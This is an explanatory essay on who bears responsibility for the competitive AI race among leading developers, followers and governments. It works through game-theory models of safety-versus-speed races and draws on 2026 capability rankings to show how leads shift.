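# Who is responsible for the AI race: leaders, followers and governments

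## The three parties and what it means to hold them responsible

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence before rivals do. The competitors are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the states that want their own companies to win. Speed is an advantage, but safety work takes time, because a developer has to test a system and sometimes hold it back when the tests go badly. Each competitor therefore pressures the others to move faster and take fewer precautions, often without meaning to.

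Suppose a company hears that a rival is about to release a new AI system, cuts its own testing short to release first, and its system then helps someone carry out a large cyberattack. The company is an obvious candidate for blame, but other parties contributed to the pressure to release early. One is the race leader, the developer with the most capable AI at the time, or the first to release a given kind of system. Another is the follower, a developer behind the leader that is trying to catch up. The third is the governments that could have made testing compulsory but did not. Does more of the responsibility lie with the developer that sets the pace, the developer that increases it by catching up, or the state that sets no binding rules?

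Each party can blame someone else. The leader can say that followers were close behind and would have reached the same point anyway. A follower can say that it was only responding to the leader. A government can say that the companies chose to race, and that foreign companies would have continued if it had stopped its own. Each of these excuses is partly true, which makes it hard to assign responsibility.

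### How a race can do harm that nobody intends

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written largely from inside OpenAI, describes how competition can reduce safety. One company spends less on safety in order to go faster. That improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their own safety spending to regain their places. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but every system is riskier. An escalation is a move that raises speed or lowers precautions and gives rivals a reason to do the same.

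The standard model of the trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies, A and B, are working on the same type of system, and each can develop it carefully or hastily. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to be careful, haste gets A to market first and earns it 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to be hasty, haste keeps A in the running and earns it 1 instead of 0. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and B, facing the same payoffs, reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The table covers only the companies' payoffs and leaves out the effects on people who live with two hastily built systems.

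Trusting B does not make care the better choice for A. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. Care is then worth 3*p* to A, and haste is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Haste is worth one point more at every value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

The game becomes a coordination problem if the company that hurries alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers desert it after an accident, or because its managers are afraid of what a hasty system might do. Now A prefers care if B is careful (3 against 2) and haste if B is hasty (1 against 0). There are two stable outcomes, one in which both companies are careful and one in which both are hasty. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that B is careful, care is worth 3*p* to A and haste is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should be careful if it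 thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. Game theorists call this version the stag hunt. Askell and colleagues point out that it is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, since every change that would solve the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, and some smaller changes would solve only the stag hunt.

A company's responsibility for racing depends partly on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that holds back alone loses out and doesn't change its rival's best move, so "We had no choice" is at least a serious defence. That defence is much weaker in a coordination problem, because a believable sign of restraint could have persuaded the rival to hold back too. A company could even do harm in this case just by making others doubt that it would hold back.

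Both games simplify a good deal. Real precautions come in degrees, and rivals can seldom see clearly what the other is doing. Askell and colleagues add that a company may "defect without intending to", because it failed to foresee what inadequate safety work would lead to. They also concede that their argument depends on an advantage in being first, which may be small. A latecomer can free-ride on the front-runner's research, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. Where the advantage is real, leading companies that are close together have more to gain from cutting corners than a company that is far ahead. So a follower can raise the pressure by closing the gap, even if its own work is careful.

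Drug companies also gain a great deal by getting to market early, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market make the maker of a dangerous drug bear more of the cost of its failures. In the table, if a government fines each hasty company 2 points, the payoff for a company that hurries alone drops from 4 to 2, and the payoff for each company when both hurry drops from 1 to −1. Each company then does better by taking care, whatever its rival does. A safety floor, meaning a minimum level of precaution that a government imposes on every competitor, has much the same effect, and neither company can impose one on the other.

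That is the case for counting governments as a third party to the race. As of February 2026, few had used their power to regulate it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. Governments do have a partial excuse. Regulators may know too little about the technology to write good rules, and bad rules can add to the danger. States can also be caught in their own prisoner's dilemma, because AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, and a country that regulates alone may lose them and gain little safety.

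### Cause, blame and duty

"Responsible" has at least three meanings, and arguments about the AI race tend to slide between them.

Imagine two ferry companies run the same crossing. The first buys a faster boat, legal and well built, and cuts the trip from forty minutes to thirty. The second, afraid of losing its passengers, starts skipping engine checks to save time, and one of its boats catches fire. A week later, a new harbour master starts work with the power to make engine checks compulsory.

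The first company helped cause the fire, because the checks would have continued if it hadn't bought a faster boat, but hardly anyone would blame it for buying one. The second company also helped cause the fire, and it is to blame because it knew what the checks were for. The harbour master did nothing to cause the fire and deserves no blame for it, but now has a stronger duty to act than anybody else on the water. A mechanic who signed off checks on another boat without doing them would be to blame for recklessness, even if that boat ran well and the mechanic caused no harm.

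An act's causal contribution is what it changed. Blame is backward-looking and concerns what a party should answer for, given what it knew and what else it could have done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help change the situation, whether or not the party is at fault for it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young is the best-known defender of keeping this duty separate from blame.

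The ferry story does not settle who is responsible in the AI race. The first company in the story was blameless because its boat was safe and it had no particular reason to expect its rival to cut corners. A race leader is in a different position if its own system is unsafe or if it has been warned for years about how rivals will respond.

Races also complicate the usual test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. Suppose five developers are all within a few months of one another. If any one dropped out, the other four would keep up the pressure. By this test none of the five caused the harm, though without them there would have been no race. For cases like this, legal theorists count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. On that reading, a developer can have contributed even if someone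 else would have done the same, but that may still be a reason to think the contribution was small.

Structural harm is harm that many parties produce together under shared rules and pressures. Some of those parties may still be to blame for it, for example if they behaved badly even by the standards of the race they were in.

### Five questions to ask of each party

A fair comparison between leaders, followers and governments has to put the same questions to all of them.

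1. **What did the party add?** The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. A developer that brings a planned release forward by a week adds less to the race than one that launches a kind of product every rival then feels bound to copy.
2. **What did it know?** This includes what it could easily have found out. It is hard for a company to plead surprise at a race if its own staff had published papers predicting one.
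3. **What else could it have done, and at what cost?** For a company the alternative is often unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or adding precautions without any assurance that rivals will do so. In the prisoner's dilemma above this costs one point. In real life the price might be a few weeks' sales or it might be the company, and the excuse is only as good as the price was high.
4. **What did it gain?** Profit does not prove fault. Still, a party that did well out of the speed has less ground for complaint when others ask it to help pay for the repairs.
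5. **Could it change the rules for everyone?** A single developer usually cannot, although it can lobby for rules or against them. A government can do so within its borders, and a few governments acting together could do it for most of the industry.

The first question is about cause, the second and third are about blame, and the fifth is mostly about future duties. The fourth, about gain, is harder to place because it can bear on both blame and duty. Gain can make a party more blameworthy if it risked other people's safety for profit, and it can give a party that did nothing wrong a duty to repair the harm. The same party can also get different answers to different questions. A new government, for example, might bear no responsibility under the first four and still have a greater duty than anyone under the fifth.

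### Leader and follower are temporary roles

Whether a developer counts as a leader or a follower depends on the date. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, tests AI models and combines its results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (18 November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, and that was the order going into December. OpenAI had led at the start of the year, in what The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* called a three-way tie.

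| Intelligence Index | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | OpenAI, 50 | Anthropic, 49 | Google, 48 |
| 27 October 2026 | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 | Google, 50 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 62 | Google, 61 |

The table shows each developer's best model. The January scores come from an older version of the index, so only their order can be compared with later rows. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, with 60% of the index based on tests whose questions or answers are private. The table doesn't show that Google briefly led during the three weeks between the last two rows. Its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, but Anthropic and then OpenAI passed it.

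Which company leads also depends on the test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall, but ahead of it on robotics and on one of the two science tests. On a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but Fable 5.2 had set a new record by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Anthropic has the better claim to the lead, but the lead is narrow.

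The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October their best model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. It scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, compared with the leader's 58. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity.

All these rankings cover models that outsiders can test. The frontier, meaning the capability of the most advanced AI system in existence, may be inside a laboratory, so a company can lead in research while it follows in release. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 entered the Intelligence Index at the top, almost five points ahead of any other developer's model. Days later Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it was "not currently available for use", so customers had to use a lower-ranked model.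 A company can also lead in release without leading in research. OpenAI became the leader in release when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, whatever its rivals had in their laboratories.

More evidence of this gap came out at the start of December. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's record two weeks earlier and proposed using such figures for pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work can keep up. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, identified three unreleased Anthropic models on the charts, from August, September and November.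 The November model was well above Fable 5.2 in general capability. OpenAI's chart also showed an unreleased model. Some staff would rather such models stayed unreleased, according to the Axios reporter Mills (2026), who drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

Research and release put pressure on rivals in different ways, which matters when assigning responsibility. A release is visible to everyone and takes customers from rivals. An internal model may speed up its owner's next step, but it gives rivals a reason to hurry only once they learn of it. Kaplan published the loss curve to help developers slow down together. Within hours, according to Wissner-Gross's newsletter *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (2026), outsiders had turned the curve into a leaderboard, and one of them put Anthropic about two months ahead of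 OpenAI.

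## The 2013 "Racing to the precipice" model

How much a two-month lead matters depends on how the race works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be without losing. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. The winner gets an enormous prize, but a disaster caused by the winner's carelessness would harm everyone. Most of the algebra is simple enough to redo by hand, so readers can change one party's conduct at a time and see how the risk changes.

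### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions take time, so the team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

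A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's safe win would be. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's safe win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

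Enmity need not involve dislike. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that it can be high because the competitors are old rivals or because losing would do them great harm. Two companies whose managers are friends could have an *e* close to 1 if second place meant bankruptcy.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would win anyway and would lose the prize in a disaster. All the danger in the model therefore comes from competition. To measure this danger, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

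### Why a small lead makes the leader careless

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by being less careful, with safety below *s* − Δ.

If the follower does this, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking gains it nothing when

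*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would win. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.05 ahead chooses only 0.05.

The follower's safety is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, as Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm in a more general version of the model. This gives the follower the same score as the leader, and the more capable team wins ties. At *e* = 1 the follower takes no precautions at all. Its carelessness never causes a disaster directly, because it never finishes its AI. The follower does harm because it would finish first if the leader took more care.

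### Average risk, and why information can raise it

The model averages over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. A high µ means ability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

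If *n* teams are scattered at random along a line of length µ, they divide it into *n* + 1 pieces, which have the same average length. The average gap between the top two teams is therefore µ/(*n* + 1). Since the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, the average risk of disaster is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), for µ up to *e*.

With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 0.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five. With more teams, it is more likely that one is close behind the leader. For µ above *e*, the formula needs an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), because some leaders are far enough ahead to reach full safety, and they cannot go beyond it. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 0.42 for two teams.

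Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks than the stronger ones. For two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
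|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.33 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 |

Ignorance lowers the risk because a team that cannot see a close rival has no reason to react to one. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all the other teams to be weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner can be dangerous if the top two are close together, which happens more often. However, the order of the last two rows can change. With µ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 0.78 if teams know only their own capability and 0.67 if they know everyone's.

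The case against openness is weaker still if luck plays a part in who wins. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small performance advantage makes victory nearly certain. Otherwise it helps more than it hurts, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. They cite the American missile programme of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four.

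In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the model's case where nobody knows anything, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Public rankings and published loss curves have since given the leading companies a much better idea of where they stand. In the model, the race between two companies becomes more dangerous when a chart shows that they are nearly level. But the model does not allow for an agreement to slow down, which the curves were published to make possible.

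### One race worked through

In this example, two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the lead is 0.3, and *e* = 1. The numbers are calculated from the model's rules. They do not appear in the 2013 paper and are not estimates of the danger from any real company.

| What changes | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | Leader | 0.7 |
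| The leader commits to full safety | 1 | just under 0.7 | Follower | 0.3 |
| The follower commits to full safety | 1 | 1 | Leader | 0 |
| A safety floor of 0.5 binds both | 0.8 | 0.5 | Leader | 0.2 |
| A safety floor of 0.5 binds only the leader | 0.5 | just under 0.2 | Follower | 0.8 |

If the leader commits to full safety, its score falls to −0.2. The follower can beat that with any safety level below 0.7, and it chooses the highest one that wins. The leader loses the race, but the risk drops by more than half.

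If the follower makes the same commitment, its score falls to −0.5. The leader can now take every precaution and still win with a score of −0.2, so the risk disappears.

A floor of 0.5 on both teams holds the follower's score to 0 at most. The leader can match that score with a safety level of 0.8, which is well above the legal minimum. In general, the leader's safety under a floor that binds everyone is

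min(1, max(Δ/*e*, floor + Δ)).

The follower cannot overtake a leader whose safety is at most floor + Δ, and doesn't want to overtake one whose safety is at most Δ/*e*. The leader picks the larger of these two levels, up to a maximum of 1. So a floor that binds everyone never increases the risk in this model, and in the example a floor of 0.7 would remove it. If enmity is below 1, a weak floor may have no effect. With *e* = 0.5 and the same capabilities, the follower already has a safety level of 0.3, so a floor of 0.2 changes nothing for either team.

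The floor lowers the risk only by restraining the follower. A floor on the follower alone would have the same effect as a floor on both, because once the follower is restrained, the leader chooses to be safer than the law requires. A floor on the leader alone can raise the risk. At 0.5, it raises the risk from 0.7 to 0.8, because it stops the leader from competing and lets the follower win with very few precautions. A rule for the leader alone would have to be stricter than 0.6 to lower the risk in this example. A country that regulates its own leading company while the follower works abroad could therefore increase the risk with a moderate rule, and would need a strict one to reduce it.

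### When the leader's restraint backfires

Whether the leader should commit to full safety depends on how far ahead it is. If it races, the risk is 1 − Δ/*e*. If it commits to full safety, the follower wins with a safety level just under 1 − Δ, so the risk is Δ. (This assumes that Δ is less than *e*. With a larger lead the leader is fully safe already.) Commitment lowers the risk only when

Δ < 1 − Δ/*e*, which is the same as Δ < *e*/(1 + *e*).

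At *e* = 1 the threshold is a lead of 0.5. A leader that is 0.6 ahead creates a risk of 0.4 by racing. If it commits to full safety instead, the follower has to cut its safety to just under 0.4 to win, which raises the risk to just over 0.6.

In a two-team race, a leader with a small lead can't justify its speed by arguing, as AI companies often do, that a less careful rival would win if it slowed down. In the main example, the follower that beats the leader has a safety level of 0.7, while the leader would have had only 0.3. The follower can be careful because it no longer has a dangerous competitor. The argument is correct for leaders with a large lead, but they could also race fairly safely.

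A third team changes this. Suppose it has a capability of 0.4, just behind the follower's 0.5. If the leader commits to full safety, the other two race each other with a gap of only 0.1, and the winner's safety is 0.1, so the risk rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The leader has a much better excuse in this race, though its lead is the same as before. The three-team version is closer to the facts of late 2026, with OpenAI and Google almost level behind Anthropic.

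The third team also weakens the case for restraint by one follower. If the team with capability 0.5 commits to full safety, the leader still has to stay ahead of the team at 0.4, so the risk falls only from 0.7 to 0.6. Both followers would have to commit for the risk to fall to zero. A minimum safety level of 0.5 for all three teams still reduces the risk to 0.2, as it did with two teams.

### Who made the difference?

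Because the model deals in risks instead of actual disasters, the usual test of causation (the "but for" test in law) becomes whether the risk would have been lower if a party had behaved differently. In the race between 0.8 and 0.5, all three parties could have lowered the risk. Full safety by the leader would have cut it by 0.4, full safety by the follower would have cut it by 0.7, and a floor of 0.5 would have cut it by 0.5.

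A test that gives the same answer for everyone cannot rank them. Nor is it meant to. When several acts are each necessary for a harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, English and American law can hold each person who committed one fully liable for it. Courts do sometimes look at how strong each causal connection was when they divide up the damages, which suggests comparing the sizes of the three differences. But these change with the lead, as the risks below show for two teams with *e* = 1:

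| Lead | Everyone races | Leader fully safe | Follower fully safe | Floor of 0.5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With a lead of 0.1, the leader's restraint does more good than the government's safety floor. With a lead of 0.3 it does less good, and with a lead of 0.6 it does harm. The follower ranks first or joint first in every case, but the comparison favours it because a government could also choose a higher floor. Each team's presence adds the same amount of risk, since either team would choose full safety if the other did not exist.

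The model can also be used to calculate what each team would lose by showing restraint. In the main example, the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.3 to 0 if it commits to full safety. The follower's payoff is 0 whether it commits or not, because it would lose the race anyway. If *e* is 0.5, committing lowers the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 0.35 but raises the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5, because the follower still comes second but in a safer world. So a follower has a poor excuse if it says it had too much to lose by being careful, at least in a two-team race where everyone knows who is ahead.

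The leader would still find it hard to trust the follower's promise. Once the leader has raised its safety to 1, a follower with *e* = 0.5 can get almost 0.7 by breaking its promise and overtaking, compared with 0.5 for keeping it. The follower needs a way to bind itself, and the obvious one is a law, so governments have a role even if all the companies want to be careful. Real followers also have more to lose by slowing down than the model allows, because the team behind sometimes wins. A company that isn't sure it is behind gives up a real chance at the prize when it slows down.

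The leader can also make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, under which the companies agree in advance that the winner will give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner has to give away half, and every company values those causes as highly as its own victory, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.5. The leader in the main example can then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6, and the risk drops from 0.7 to 0.4. Conversely, a company or government that persuades developers that a rival's success would be a catastrophe increases enmity and makes the race more dangerous, even if it never builds anything.

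### What the model leaves out

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought the arms-race model was probably too simple to fit reality well. In comments for *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on a book by Bostrom, Brundage wrote that the model was mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. Brundage questioned the assumption that safety always slows development. If customers prefer careful companies, or if a system has to be reliable to be useful, some precautions help a developer compete, so competition is no excuse for skipping them.

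The model also leaves out time. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the danger arrives only when somebody wins, so nobody can pause after a worrying test or watch what a rival does next. The distance to the finish never changes, and teams have no lesser products to sell along the way. Newer models, such as the one in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), make the risk depend on how far the frontier has moved ahead of safety research. The 2013 model also assumes that the loser's precautions don't affect the risk directly. That is hard to believe of companies that all run powerful systems before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this assumption and found that the more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care.

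The teams in the model also don't learn from one another. A real leader can publish its safety research, which makes precautions easier for everybody, or share what it knows in exchange for a competitor's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Since the follower's restraint matters so much in the 2013 model, being able to trade for it would add to what a leader could reasonably be expected to do.

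The race in the 2013 model happens only once, so no team can build a reputation or punish a rival for neglecting safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides development into many rounds. Developers that follow safety procedures spend resources to do so, while those that ignore them move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Only the careless developer suffers this setback, however, so the 2019 model leaves out the 2013 model's risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

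The 2013 model does not include governments. The safety floor in the example is imposed from outside, costs nothing to enforce and applies to every team, wherever it is. Real governments have to find out how careful a company has been. Some are competitors themselves, and a government whose rules apply only within its borders may be able to bind only the leader.

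## Game theory and a behavioural experiment from 2026

Since the 2013 model, economists have built others in which companies can slow down, speed up again or stop while their rivals react. In these models a leader can sometimes hold back without losing much, and a follower can sometimes hurry without adding to the danger.

### A leader that waits and a follower that hurries

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each choose how fast their capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change that speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 and determines the safety line, the highest capability that carries no risk. A company that keeps racing will eventually be above the line.

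Once either company is above the line, both face a hazard rate, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate depends only on how far the more capable company is above the line. A follower adds no direct risk until it catches up, however fast it is going. Pausing doesn't immediately remove the risk, because the leader's existing systems are still ahead of safety research. If the leader is 0.2 above the line and *g* is 1/2, it has to wait 0.4 units of time for the line to reach it.

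A company with capability *A* and a rival at *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*) until a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Here α is how fast its profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast its profit shrinks as its rival improves. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies gain if they advance together.

In one equilibrium of this game, the leader waits while the follower races to join it. A leader on the safety line moves at speed *g*, just fast enough to stay on it. A leader slightly above the line usually pauses. A leader far above it keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to disaster for a long time. Once both companies are on the line, they move at speed *g* and there is no more risk.

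In this equilibrium, a follower that hurries does not escalate the race. The leader waits until the follower arrives, and would be less willing to wait if the follower took longer. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a follower makes the race more dangerous by closing the gap. The results differ because the follower in this equilibrium slows down when it arrives.

### When both would rather wait but neither does

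The follower might not slow down, because racing forever can also be an equilibrium. Whether it is depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety line exactly as attractive as it is under the model's actual hazard, which can rise as the race goes on.

| Effective hazard | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
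|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No | Yes |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Yes | No |

The cutoffs come from comparing the danger with the extra growth from racing. A company that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − *g*. If both companies race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. When the effective hazard is lower than that, both would rather race. But if a company's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress does the same harm whether or not the company joins in, so the company gains the full (1 − *g*)α by racing too. Between the cutoffs, therefore, both companies would be better off pacing, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race regardless, which makes this a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

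In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. The leader starts on the safety line with a lead of 0.1. The payoffs below are per unit of the leader's starting profit rate. The first two payoffs come from the paper, and the third follows from the same formulas with the example's discount rate of 3.

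| What the leader does | What the follower does after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the follower catches up, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Paces | 0.370 |

In this example, a leader that slows down loses about 1.5% of its payoff if its rival never slows down, and gains about 7% if the rival reciprocates. The leader should wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to slow down on arrival. "Our rivals would never stop" is therefore a poor excuse for racing here unless the leader is nearly sure of it. The excuse is better when the danger is lower. At an effective hazard of 0.5, a leader that waits loses about 7.5% if its rival never slows down, and gains nothing even if the rival reciprocates.

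Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the companies. The companies in the model can't speed up safety research themselves, and they care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if the companies counted any of the harm to other people.

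### Rivals that hide their progress or might never stop

A leader can wait safely only if it would notice a rival starting to race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and releasing it. Until the release, rivals can't see the model, and it brings neither profit nor risk. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before anyone responds.

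Suppose the hazard rate above the line is always 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged. Two companies that are level and pace forever get 0.4 each. A company that breaks away gets only 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but 0.410 if the rival takes one unit of time to notice, which is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing can be sustained if the lag is at most about 0.61 units. Pacing can be sustained with any lag when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, but no lag is short enough when it is below the lower cutoff.

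A developer with secret models can therefore make restraint harder for everyone, even if it keeps to the safe pace itself, because its rivals cannot check. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such a developer could let an outside evaluator follow its internal research, as the non-profit METR does at some companies.

Seeing a rival stop matters as much as seeing it speed up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that cannot restart once they stop. Danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of capability. At that level, a company would prefer to stop even if its rival's technology were frozen, so whichever stops first knows that the other will follow.

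When the news arrives late, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps racing. In the paper's main example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 units of time, and disaster is then certain. With a shorter delay, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium.

That result assumes each company knows that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that fear their rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. With an average delay of two units, their formulas give these results:

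| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both companies always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational companies may stop at once or never |
| Above about 17% | Rational companies can stop at once, and the chance that both race forever has a ceiling |

At a 50% chance, the ceiling is about 4%. This small amount of trust is enough because, in the example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. A real company might see much less to gain.

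Better monitoring can make matters worse. A company that learns quickly when its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof instead of stopping at the agreed time. If each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, they can still stop together when the average delay in learning of a stop is more than about 2.3 units of time. When it is less than about 0.56 units, one company can risk stopping first and letting the other follow. At delays in between, both race until disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a larger improvement would support.

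A company's reputation matters here as well as its conduct. A developer that convinces its rivals it will never stop gives them a reason to keep going, whether or not that is true.

### How more competitors add to the pressure

These models include only two companies, so they can't show what happens when another joins the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models any number of companies, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If a fixed amount of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. A new follower can raise the risk even if it never leads, because it changes how the others divide their resources.

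When more than a critical number of companies compete, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This excuses a company for racing, but not for opposing a rule that binds them all. Even without such a rule, a company in the model can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower itself and spend more on safety.

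Whether governments reduce the risk by restricting chips or other resources depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, giving each one more resources can lower the risk because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above a critical number of competitors, more resources raise the risk.

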